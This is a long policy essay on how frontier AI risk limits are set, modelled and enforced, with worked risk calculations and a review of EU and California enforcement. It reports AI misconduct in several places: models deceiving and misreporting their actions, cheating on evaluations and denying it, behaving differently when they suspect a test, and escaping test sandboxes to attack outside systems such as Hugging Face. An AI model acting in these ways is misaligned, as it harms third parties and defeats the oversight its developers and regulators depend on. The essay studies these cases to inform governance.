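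OpenAI's decision to scrap the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra is good evidence that a developer will sometimes give up a release for safety reasons, but it is much weaker evidence about the thresholds in OpenAI's published framework. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two tests, one of staying within authorised limits and the other of reporting its own actions. These tests measure what a model tends to do, while the published tiers mostly describe what it is able to do. If OpenAI had released the model anyway, an outsider would have struggled to show that the company had broken its framework.

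A company that compares a new model only with its predecessor is also using a weak standard, because the new model can pass with whatever level of deception the previous one had.

The company's interests also overlapped with the public's more than they often will. Customers don't want a model that misreports its work or exceeds its instructions, so OpenAI had commercial reasons to hold it back. A harder case would be a model that served its customers perfectly but made attacks on other people easier. Four weeks later, OpenAI published a safety report on a related model, GPT-6.1 Terra. The report, *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), covers tests of whether the model respects warnings and avoids deceiving users.

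### Should a company set its own limit?

Even a developer that applied its standard perfectly would face an objection about its right to choose the standard. The argument has three premises:

1. The people exposed to a catastrophic risk from a frontier model have not agreed to bear it.
2. The developer gains by going ahead.
3. Anyone who gains by exposing others to a risk they have not agreed to should not decide how large the risk may be.

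If all three are true, the developer should not set the limit.

People can benefit from a technology without agreeing to its risks. Many patients in a hospital that loses its network to an attacker benefit from AI, but they never accepted a developer's terms of service. HSE's limits reflect a similar distinction, since the limit for members of the public, who have the risk imposed on them, is ten times stricter than for workers. Nobody could get everyone's individual consent to a large technology, so the realistic substitute is a decision by elected politicians, such as the one about Canvey Island.

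The second premise needs qualifying because a disaster would also hurt the developer. Even so, the judgment-proof problem leaves the developer with too little reason to avoid the largest harms.

The third premise is the most open to dispute. Companies routinely make decisions about other people's safety. A carmaker, for example, chooses how strong to make its brakes, but it has to meet minimum standards that the state sets, and pedestrians can rely on those standards without trusting the company. Frontier developers have no comparable minimum for catastrophic risk. The premise seems right for large risks to strangers, though it still allows developers to estimate the risk and set stricter limits than the law does.

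One objection is that regulators lack the knowledge to set a limit. A rule of 1 in 5,000 would be useless if officials could not tell whether a model met it, and the developer's own staff design many of the tests. HSE faced a similar problem with hazardous chemicals in workplace air. Scientists often could not estimate the probability of cancer from years of exposure, so the regulator limited the dose instead. A capability threshold similarly substitutes for a measured risk.

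In the process HSE described in 2001, one committee considered the scientific evidence for an exposure limit and another, which included employers and employees, weighed the costs and practical difficulties. The public could comment before the Health and Safety Commission, which oversaw HSE at the time, approved the limit. If scientists could not identify a safe level for a serious hazard, the commission set the limit at what companies could reasonably achieve in the job where exposure was hardest to control. Employers had to reduce exposure further where that was reasonably practicable.

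A public body could set capability thresholds for frontier models in much the same way, with developers supplying evidence but not making the final decision. The process would have to be faster than it is for chemicals, because frontier models change while committees deliberate. Thresholds such as "helps a novice make a known pathogen" could outlast several generations of models, but regulators would have to keep updating the tests.

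Another objection is that a fixed number invites false precision. Suppose a developer estimates the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 10,000, but its experts consider anything from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million plausible. The estimate would meet a limit of 1 in 5,000, but a small change in the assumptions would push it over. A developer that wants to release its model has an incentive to choose assumptions that keep the estimate under the limit. Older industries have the same problem. *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, by the safety consultants Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, criticises how companies use numerical targets of this kind.

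This is a strong reason not to use a number as a simple pass mark, but a weaker reason to have no limit at all, because a developer that releases a model has accepted some level of risk whether or not it writes that level down. HSE demands stricter precautions as uncertainty grows, and sometimes gives more weight to an accident's potential severity than to its likelihood. If the same approach were applied to AI, a poor risk estimate would be a reason for more safeguards.

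### Limits set by the state

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) propose a compromise in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*. Developers would first decide how much risk is too much, then use that limit to set thresholds for which capabilities need stronger safeguards, and rely mainly on those capability thresholds to make decisions. They consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to define the risk limit. The proposal would make capability thresholds easier to criticise, because a developer would have to explain how each one keeps the risk below a stated level.

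Governments have so far had a smaller role. In the 2024 Seoul commitments, companies agreed to take input on their thresholds from trusted actors, including their home governments "as appropriate". California's SB 27 would give the state more authority, but it would limit the computing power that developers use for research rather than the risk from any particular model.

OpenAI itself has asked for more outside rules. In a policy statement, it supports international approaches to "determining when and how development should slow or stop". On the day it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing a frontier reinforcement learning run (a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards). The documentation would ideally be a safety case, a structured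 argument from evidence that the risk is low enough. A law that required safety cases would raise the question of how low the risk must be, and a developer could not answer it convincingly by citing its own preference.

Calculating expected deaths will not fully settle which risks the public would accept. In 1993, four young people died on a canoeing trip at Lyme Bay in England. The Health and Safety Commission consulted the public on licensing companies that run such activities, while acknowledging that few people had died in them and that governments normally required licences only for much more dangerous work. People still wanted licensing, and the rules took effect in 1996. The Health and Safety Executive attributes this to the very high standard of care society expects from anyone in charge of young people. A government setting limits for frontier AI would also have to ask people which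 risks they find hardest to accept. A model that deceives its users, for example, might worry them more than its expected death toll would suggest.

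## Duties about risks that cannot yet be measured

Public consultation can show which risks people find hardest to accept, but not how large those risks are. The EU and three US states have nevertheless passed laws that require developers to address dangers whose likelihood nobody can measure. Whether such duties are fair depends partly on what developers could learn about these dangers if they investigated them.

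### Known odds, unknown odds and unknown hazards

In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can measure the odds, from uncertainty, where they can't. One of his examples of risk was bursting champagne bottles. A producer knows from experience roughly how many will burst, so it can treat the loss as an ordinary cost. A business decision with no close precedent involves uncertainty, because there are no similar cases to count.

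AI laws use the word "risk" both for harms whose probability can be estimated and for harms whose probability is unknown. Criminals have attacked hospitals with ransomware often enough for an insurer to roughly estimate next year's attacks. Epidemics are also a familiar hazard, but nobody has comparable figures for the chance that a frontier model will help someone start one.

Other hazards go unnoticed until they cause an incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models gained access to other organisations' real systems during tests of their hacking ability. The models' instructions said they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Tests meant to measure a danger therefore created one. One of the break-ins happened in January 2026, and Anthropic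 did not notice it for more than six months.

A law can set a maximum for a risk with known odds. If the hazard is known but its odds are not, the law can still require tests and safeguards against it. If nobody has thought of the hazard, a law can only require developers to keep looking and to react quickly to what they find.

### Why the usual methods struggle

Engineers have long estimated the odds of disasters that have rarely or never happened. The US government's Reactor Safety Study of 1975 broke nuclear accidents down into smaller failures, gave each a probability, and combined the probabilities. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, September 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, explains why this method transfers poorly to frontier AI. The method works best when engineers can list in advance the ways a system might fail, and nobody can do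 that for a model that people use for almost anything.

Forecasts of AI catastrophes are also hard to check because there are too few past events. Insurers can check a model of flood risk against flood records, but no AI catastrophe has occurred. Records of ordinary cyberattacks are of limited help because they rarely show whether the attacker used AI. This problem will get worse as more attackers use AI, because researchers will have fewer attacks without it for comparison.

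Unlike equipment faults, attackers also look for weaknesses in a safety plan and adapt. According to Jackson and colleagues, most current risk models represent one likely attack against a fixed defence. But attackers and defenders both change their methods, sometimes during a single attack. The AI models change too, so a risk estimate can be out of date within months. Participants in the workshop generally thought that researchers should revise their estimates after specific events, such as the release of a much more capable model, and not only on fixed dates.

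### What tests can show

Developers assess risk mainly by testing what a model can do. Passing a test is good evidence that a model has an ability, but failing is weaker evidence that it does not, since someone with better tools or more patience might get the model to succeed. Harm also depends on who uses the model and how well their targets defend themselves, so even an accurate score does not measure risk.

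Models can also distort the results by cheating. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks and found that all five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). In one case, a configuration error had made the task impossible, and the model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's systems, which set off a security alert. AISI treats its counts of cheating as minimums because its detection software may miss some attempts. Cheating can inflate a model's score, but it also gives the developer worrying evidence about the model.

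A different problem arises when a model suspects that it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* warned in December 2026 that several properties that make AI systems easy to monitor are weakening. In one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended. According to the Chinese news site ifeng, Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

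More realistic tests are only a partial solution. In earlier work, AISI improved its test software until models could not reliably distinguish the setting from real use, but the models could still recognise an alignment test by its task when asked. This is hard to fix because testing whether a model would sabotage its employer means giving it an opportunity to do so, which few ordinary users would provide.

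A model that suspects a test may still behave normally, and the evidence on this is mixed:

- **Anthropic's own audits.** In 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, awareness of being tested appeared to shape a substantive choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The forum writer cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic barely estimated how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.
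- **A small outside experiment.** peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to take a forbidden shortcut. It did so in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The previous version barely changed, going from 57% to 53%. The writer calls the work very tentative.
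- **A comparison with real use.** Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied six models at OpenAI. All six did worse in safety tests than in comparable real situations. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for changed the results substantially, and a false explanation moved them in the opposite direction from a true one.

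Peralice's result suggests that tests can make a model look safer than it is, while the OpenAI study suggests that they can make it look worse. A developer therefore can't correct test scores by adjusting them all in the same direction. A good result on an alignment test should count for little until the developer has compared it with the model's behaviour in real use.

### From a test score to an estimate of harm

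A risk model here is a calculation that connects what an AI model can do to the harm that might follow. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed public attempt. It presents nine models of different kinds of cyberattack, such as ransomware and the disruption of infrastructure. Each model calculates the expected damage per year by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success.

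An attacker has to complete several steps, so the chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each one. If an attack has five steps and the attacker has an 80% chance of completing each, the whole attack succeeds about 33% of the time (0.8⁵). If AI raises each chance modestly, to 90%, the attack succeeds about 59% of the time (0.9⁵), nearly twice as often.

Murray and colleagues first estimated the risk with little or no AI, using case studies, intelligence on attackers and expert review. They then estimated how much each quantity would change if an AI model reached a given score on two hacking benchmarks. Nine cybersecurity experts made these estimates for one kind of attack. For the other kinds of attack, the researchers used language models prompted to act as experts, and a human expert checked the results for implausible figures.

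The AI systems of the time increased the estimated risk in seven of the nine cases. Human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. The simulated experts gave similar probabilities to the humans but often expected smaller increases in the quantities, and they were more confident. Jackson and colleagues point out that using simulated experts is circular, because the systems making the estimates are the same kind as those being assessed.

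Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions. They published the numbers so that experts could see exactly where they disagree, which is harder when everyone writes "moderate risk". The figures also predate the first OpenAI model to reach the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, so they are more useful for showing the method than for estimating current risk.

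### A 2,000-fold range

Biological attacks are harder to model than cyberattacks. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes that cybersecurity experts can consult decades of incident data, while experts on biological weapons have to reason largely about attacks that never occurred.

Suppose experts think that people make between one and ten serious attempts a year to cause a biological disaster, and that without AI each attempt has a 0.1% to 1% chance of success. They also think that a new model would multiply that chance by somewhere between 1.2 and 5. The number of extra disasters a year is the number of attempts, times the original chance, times the multiplier minus one:

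| | Low | High | High divided by low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of success without the model | 0.1% | 1% | 10 |
| Multiplier minus one | 0.2 | 4 | 20 |
| Extra disasters a year | 0.0002 | 0.4 | 2,000 |

The estimates range from one extra disaster every 5,000 years to two every five years. The range is this wide because the uncertainties in the inputs multiply, even though no single input looks wildly uncertain. The multiplier contributes the most. It ranges from 1.2 to 5, so the increase in risk ranges from 20% to 400%, which is a factor of 20 rather than about four.

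All three inputs are unlikely to be at their lowest or highest at once. Researchers account for this with a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer picks a value for each input at random, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times. If the inputs are independent and every proportional change within each range is equally likely, 90% of the results fall between about 0.001 and 0.07 extra disasters a year, which is still about a 70-fold range.

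The simulation looks more precise than it is, because the inputs may not be independent. An AI model that is good at one step of an attack is often good at the others, so an expert who underestimates it at one step will probably underestimate it at others too. Jackson and colleagues say that most current risk models assume independence even though this is rarely justified. Accounting for the connections takes a lot of work, since five inputs have ten pairs that might be related and ten inputs have 45. A risk model also covers only the scenarios someone thought to include, so its total may be too low.

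These estimates are more useful for comparing safeguards. If a safeguard halves the increase in the attackers' chance of success, it halves the number of extra disasters at both ends of the range. Two experts whose estimates of the danger differ 2,000-fold can therefore agree that this safeguard is better than one that cuts the increase by a tenth. But the model gives them no basis for agreeing that the remaining risk is acceptable.

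### Asking experts carefully

Many of the inputs are judgements, so the way researchers ask for them matters. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion to the cyberattack study, uses a procedure called IDEA, for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Each expert first estimates alone. The group then discusses its disagreements, everyone estimates again, and the researchers combine the answers. Experts give a range as well as a best guess, which helps reduce overconfidence.

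*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a much larger exercise, in which 272 experts assessed 24 risks. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and see how others responded. The experts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 above 10% for 18 of the risks if companies and governments carried on as usual. Even with practical precautions, they put it above 10% for five, including dangerous capabilities and the concentration of power.

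These percentages are weaker evidence than the number of experts suggests. The study's examples of a catastrophe were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, and the second is far more likely than the first. Discussion can also make experts agree without making their estimates more accurate. Nobody has been able to check predictions of AI catastrophes against outcomes, as weather forecasters do every day. The study is better evidence that many specialists take these dangers seriously than that any particular percentage is correct.

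### Written safety arguments

Some developers set out their reasoning in a structured document instead of relying on a single number. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), about Claude Mythos Preview, starts with a threat model and specific ways the AI model might cause harm. It then presents evidence about training, monitoring and relevant abilities, such as whether the model can keep secrets. This format lets a critic challenge a particular step. For example, if the argument depends on monitors detecting sabotage, a critic can test the monitors.

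A persuasive document can still omit inconvenient evidence. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed a later Anthropic document for METR, an independent evaluation organisation. The reviewers worked only from the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, but it made no redactions and METR did not change its conclusions. Reviewers who see only a company's report can find gaps in its reasoning, but they would struggle to discover a test result that the company left out.

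### Is it fair to blame a developer for what nobody foresaw?

A developer could cite all these difficulties in its defence. It might argue that developers have no duty to prevent these risks because the risks are unforeseeable, and no one can owe a duty to prevent what they cannot foresee.

Developers can foresee a hazard without knowing how likely it is. They name biological weapons and cyberattacks in their own safety frameworks, and the EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to assess both. These harms are therefore foreseeable, even if developers can't say whether to expect one every five years or every 5,000. The claim that the risks are unforeseeable is more plausible for hazards that nobody has imagined. Ziosi and colleagues describe methods for anticipating misuse as immature, so even a careful company may miss such a hazard.

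Two court cases about the same fire show how foreseeability works in the law of negligence. In 1951 the ship *Wagon Mound* spilled furnace oil into Sydney Harbour. Sparks from welding set the oil alight, and the fire damaged a wharf and two other ships. The wharf's owner lost its case in 1961 because the court accepted that the ship's operator could not reasonably have known that the oil would burn on water. The owner of the damaged ships won in 1966 after presenting different evidence, which showed that the *Wagon Mound*'s engineer should have recognised a small risk of fire. The court held that a reasonable person would not ignore even a small risk when preventing it was easy.

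The 1966 decision supports a duty to take precautions against unlikely disasters when the burden of doing so is small. It gives less guidance when the burden is large, such as delaying a model that would benefit many people.

### A duty to investigate

The other claim is that no one can owe a duty to prevent what they cannot foresee. This is reasonable if they had no way to find out, but people can be responsible for their own ignorance. Someone who drives at night without headlights may be unable to see a pedestrian, but is still at fault for driving without headlights. Similarly, a developer that never tests whether its model can help people work with pathogens cannot excuse itself by saying it did not know the model could.

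Investigation can greatly reduce the uncertainty. Jackson and colleagues point to uplift studies, which measure how much better people do at a task with a model than without it. Suppose a developer in the earlier example ran such a study and narrowed the multiplier from between 1.2 and 5 to between 1.2 and 1.5. The highest estimate would fall from 0.4 extra disasters a year to 0.05, and the gap between the lowest and highest estimates would shrink from 2,000-fold to 250-fold. The developer could do little to narrow the other two inputs. Intelligence agencies probably know more about how many people attempt such attacks, so governments have to do some of the investigating.

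A duty to investigate should depend on how much harm the hazard could do and whether the result could change a decision. Critics can object that without these limits the duty would have no end, because there is always another test to run. It would be reasonable to demand a costly trial before releasing a model that might help a novice make a pathogen, but not before releasing a small update that leaves the model's knowledge of biology unchanged.

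### Who has to prove what

When an estimate is this uncertain, the burden of proof can decide the outcome. Suppose a law allowed a model to cause no more than one extra disaster a century, or 0.01 a year. The estimates in the example run from 0.0002 to 0.4, so nobody can show which side of the limit the model is on. On the same evidence, the developer can release the model if the regulator has to prove that it is too dangerous, but must hold it back if the developer has to prove that it is safe enough.

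There are good reasons to place the burden of proof on whoever creates the risk. The developer chose to build the model, expects to profit from it, and has most of the evidence. If the regulator had to prove that the model was dangerous, the developer would benefit from not running tests. Drug companies already have to show that a medicine is safe and effective before they can sell it in the US.

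A drug trial with a few thousand patients can reveal common side effects, but no trial could show that a model will cause less than one disaster a century. A developer that had to prove this could never release a frontier model. Lawmakers who want that result should vote for a ban openly instead of setting a test that nobody can pass.

Lawyers distinguish the burden of producing evidence from the burden of persuading the judge. Developers should always have to produce evidence, because nobody else can. They should also have to persuade the regulator, but only that they have good grounds for going ahead. Those grounds should be stronger when the worst case is worse. The EU is closer to this than California. Signatories to the Code must justify their judgement that the risks are acceptable, while California's attorney general has to show that a developer broke the law.

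### Doing what current knowledge allows

Tying the duty to the state of the art, meaning the best methods available at the time, could also make it fair. A developer would have to use good methods as they appeared but would not be at fault for lacking methods that nobody had invented. The EU's product liability rules similarly include a defence for undiscoverable defects.

The Code requires "state of the art" methods for modelling systemic risk, but Jackson and colleagues note that it does not define them and that experts have reached no consensus on what they are. The requirement is therefore wide open to dispute. It also shares a weakness with the product liability defence, since a problem that every developer neglects never becomes part of the state of the art. The judge in the tugboat case avoided this weakness by refusing to treat common practice as the measure of reasonable care.

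Germany's Federal Constitutional Court went further in a 1978 case about licensing a nuclear reactor at Kalkar. The law required the precautions that current science and technology called for. The court held that the authorities had to refuse the licence if science showed a precaution to be necessary but engineers could not yet provide it. It also held that no law can exclude every danger, and that citizens have to accept the risks that remain beyond the limits of practical reason.

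If research showed that a certain kind of model needs a monitor that reliably detects sabotage, but nobody had managed to build one, a developer required only to follow common practice could still release the model. Under Germany's Kalkar rule, the developer would have to wait. That rule suits the most severe risks better, provided that the regulator bases the required precautions on published evidence and not merely on someone's view that they are desirable.

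### Precaution and its critics

The precautionary principle is a more general answer to uncertainty. The version in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment says that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. It does not specify how much precaution to take. Stronger versions prohibit an activity until its supporters show that it is safe.

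The law professor Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong versions of the precautionary principle contradict themselves, because precautions create risks too. Delaying a frontier model might prevent an attack, but it might also deprive hospitals of a tool for finding flaws in their networks. A principle that forbids every serious risk would forbid both releasing the model and delaying it. Sunstein still accepts a narrower principle for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate.

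The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defended a limited version of the precautionary principle in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). Gardiner would choose the option with the least bad worst case if three conditions hold: reliable probabilities are unavailable, some options could have unacceptable outcomes, and people care relatively little about what they might gain by taking the risk. Frontier AI often meets the first two. The third is harder to meet because people care a great deal about some of the possible gains, such as a model that helps to cure diseases. The case for precaution is therefore strongest when people would lose little by waiting, for example when a developer could spend two weeks testing whether a slightly better coding assistant can help users work with pathogens before releasing it.

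Lawmakers face a similar choice, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evidence dilemma". Rules made early may turn out to be useless or harmful, but if lawmakers wait for clear evidence, the harm they hoped to prevent may happen first. Laws can ease the dilemma by requiring developers to investigate now and attaching stronger duties to particular findings. In the example, a law could require an uplift study of every new frontier model, and extra safeguards only if the study found that the model at least doubled an attacker's chance of success.

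Jackson and colleagues point out that nobody can fully validate a forecast of catastrophe without the catastrophes it is supposed to help prevent. Lawmakers therefore need to decide in advance what weaker evidence would be enough, because insisting on full validation is in effect a decision not to act.

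## How regulators check and punish

Regulators who accept weaker evidence still have to obtain it, mostly from the developer that ran the tests and wrote the report. If Tarn, the invented developer, runs five hacking tests and leaves out the worst result, an official will see four good results and no obvious gap. To check the report, the official needs access to the model, people who know how to test it, and time. This is harder than checking a meat plant's records, which an inspector can do by swabbing a carcass.

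A developer can also mislead a regulator unintentionally, because it can't report an incident it hasn't noticed. The effectiveness of a duty to manage one's own risk therefore depends on how well compliance is checked. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises an open letter to EU leaders arguing that the AI Act's most demanding obligations depend on what developers declare about themselves. California has even less checking. The advocacy group ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that enforcement there depends on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

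### The EU's six steps

Suppose Tarn tells the AI Office that its model cannot break into hospital networks, and the AI Office doubts it. The EU's powers allow for six steps, from mildest to most severe:

1. The AI Office holds a technical dialogue with Tarn's staff about how they tested the model. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls these dialogues "a first tool of choice".
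2. It sends a formal request for information, such as the full results of all five tests.
3. It evaluates the model itself or appoints independent experts to do so. It can demand access through an API or other technical means, including source code.
4. It orders Tarn to reduce the risk, for example by adding safeguards.
5. The Commission fines Tarn up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.
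6. The AI Office has Tarn restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The Commission does not have to take every step. It can fine a company that ignores a request for information, and it can order a withdrawal without imposing a fine first. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes another way to end a case. Tarn could offer to limit the model's hacking abilities to vetted security firms, and the Commission could make that promise binding and close the case. This could fix a problem much faster than going to court, although someone would still have to check that Tarn kept the promise.

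A panel of 60 independent experts, which the EU set up in June 2026, can also alert the Commission to a specific risk. The Commission can then start an evaluation even if Tarn's own documents look satisfactory.

### The first four months

The Commission could not use these powers until 2 August 2026. Before then, EU regulators depended on companies to cooperate voluntarily, as The Decoder noted when OpenAI offered the Commission access to a cybersecurity model. IAPP, an association of privacy and AI governance professionals, reported a Commission spokesperson as saying that once the powers began, the Commission would ensure it had access to Anthropic's Mythos model if needed.

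The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received them. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) explains that developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their duties under Article 55. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many safety incidents they had had, where these affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

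All of this belongs to the second step, and the open letter that Uuk summarises urged the Commission to move on to evaluations, fines and, where necessary, market removal. But four months is a short time to judge a regulator. Christoph compares the AI Office with the Commission team that enforces EU rules on large online platforms. That team opened cases within months and imposed no fines in them during the first year, but Christoph thinks the cases made platforms take the rules more seriously. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because a frontier developer can release several major models while a regulator spends a year asking questions.

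Staffing is a more serious limit. In July the AI Office had 145 staff, including 34 who worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety, as Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Those 72 people are about two for each company that received a request in August. The Commission has proposed 38 more staff, if the 2027 EU budget funds them. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an AI risk nonprofit, told Soares that the AI Office should concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models. That seems right, since checking a frontier developer's work might be possible with 20 officials but not with two.

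### Enforcing SB 53

Only California's attorney general can enforce SB 53, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). The lawyers Hirst and Hossain reported that the attorney general's office planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" for its growing work on AI laws.

The first public test of California's AI safety law came within six weeks of it taking effect. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaching its own safety framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI had rated the model "high" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project read the framework as requiring special safeguards at that risk level against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety work, and said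 that OpenAI did not appear to have them in place.

OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the safety report released with the model. It also said its tests had found no such autonomy, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy.

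OpenAI may be right about what it meant, but its defence would weaken the law if courts accepted it. A company could write an unclear promise, then say on release day that the promise did not apply. Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, and the same approach would suit safety frameworks, because only the developer can make them clearer. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

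### When models broke into other companies' systems

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with their usual safeguards switched off. The models escaped the closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, where they apparently expected to find the test answers. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes an attack by hundreds of AI agents that lasted about two and a half days.

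Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack without OpenAI's help. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI took days to connect the attack to its own testing. Other cases soon emerged, including Anthropic's four break-ins and a similar incident at Meta. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which OpenAI had not disclosed. Hugging Face, the developers and journalists revealed these cases, and no regulator appears to have found any of them first.

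OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face attack under SB 53. In Mission Local, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state considered the attack below the reporting threshold, and that the law did not cover the Anthropic, Meta or German incidents either. No one had died or been injured. KQED adds that the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. An exclusion makes sense while a test stays in its closed environment, since developers should be free to provoke bad behaviour where it can't hurt anyone, but it makes little sense once the model has reached another company's servers.

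SB 53's other duties still applied, including following the published framework and, as the law firm O'Melveny explains, regularly sending the state an assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. But these assessments can include only dangers that the company has recognised.

In the EU, the duties to reduce systemic risk and report serious incidents were already in force in July. They cover models on the EU market, but it is less clear whether they covered the unreleased model that took part in the Hugging Face attack. According to Euronext, Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had told them privately about their incidents before going public. That conflicts with Brando Benifei's complaint that the EU learned of the attack from a blog post, unless the Commission knew and did not tell members of the European Parliament. The Commission could not impose fines until August,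 so it started with informal contact and then sent its formal questions.

In response, a group of US state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI on 4 August, in a letter published by the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026). At the end of September, California opened a formal investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legally binding demand for information. Duball notes in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that reports of a wider Federal Trade Commission inquiry into OpenAI and other developers had appeared a day earlier.

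California sued OpenAI in November. The complaint alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous, missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, broke its internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards. It also says OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. No court has ruled on these allegations yet.

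The complaint's first page cites California's unfair competition and nuisance laws, not SB 53, even though SB 53 seems written for companies that break their own safety policies and mislead the public. One likely reason is that SB 53 covers such conduct only where it concerns the published framework or catastrophic risk, which the act defines narrowly. Another is that the older laws let the state ask a judge to order changes at OpenAI, while SB 53 mainly offers a penalty too small to matter much to the company.

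The figure of 80 incidents came from an investigation rather than from California's reporting duty, even though OpenAI allegedly withheld the details. But investigations usually start only after something has gone wrong, so they are a poor substitute for routine reports. OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen SB 53 after the attack, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

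Better reporting rules would help only with incidents that someone notices. According to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026), METR told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them. A regulator could require developers to show that their monitoring works, for example by staging a harmless escape and timing how long the company takes to notice.

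### When a fine outweighs an early release

If a company cares only about money, a fine deters it when the expected fine is larger than the gain from breaking the rule. This means p × F > G, where p is the chance that the company has to pay, F is the fine and G is the gain.

Suppose a developer can release a model four weeks early by skipping required tests. The early release adds 10% to its revenue during those weeks, and all the extra revenue is profit. The table compares two such developers, one with $20 billion in annual revenue and one just over the $500 million threshold for a large developer under SB 53.

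| | $500 million in revenue | $20 billion in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from releasing early | $3.8 million | $154 million |
| Maximum penalty in California for one violation | $1 million | $1 million |
| Maximum EU fine at 3% of turnover | $15 million | $600 million |
| Chance of the maximum EU fine needed to cancel the gain | 26% | 26% |

For the smaller company, the alternative maximum of €15 million may be slightly higher than 3% of turnover.

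A single penalty under California's SB 53 would not deter either company, even if it were certain to be imposed. The state would have to prove four violations to cancel out the smaller company's gain and 154 to cancel out the larger one's. The penalty is therefore a modest deterrent for a company that barely counts as large, and almost no deterrent for the companies most likely to build the most dangerous models.

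The EU's maximum fine rises with a company's revenue, so it deters both companies equally well. But a 26% chance of the maximum fine is high for a regulator with 72 people working on compliance and safety. If the chance were 5%, the fine would have to exceed $3 billion to deter the larger company, which is about 15% of its revenue and five times what the law allows. Giving the AI Office enough staff to double the chance of catching a skipped test would have the same effect in this calculation as doubling the fine.

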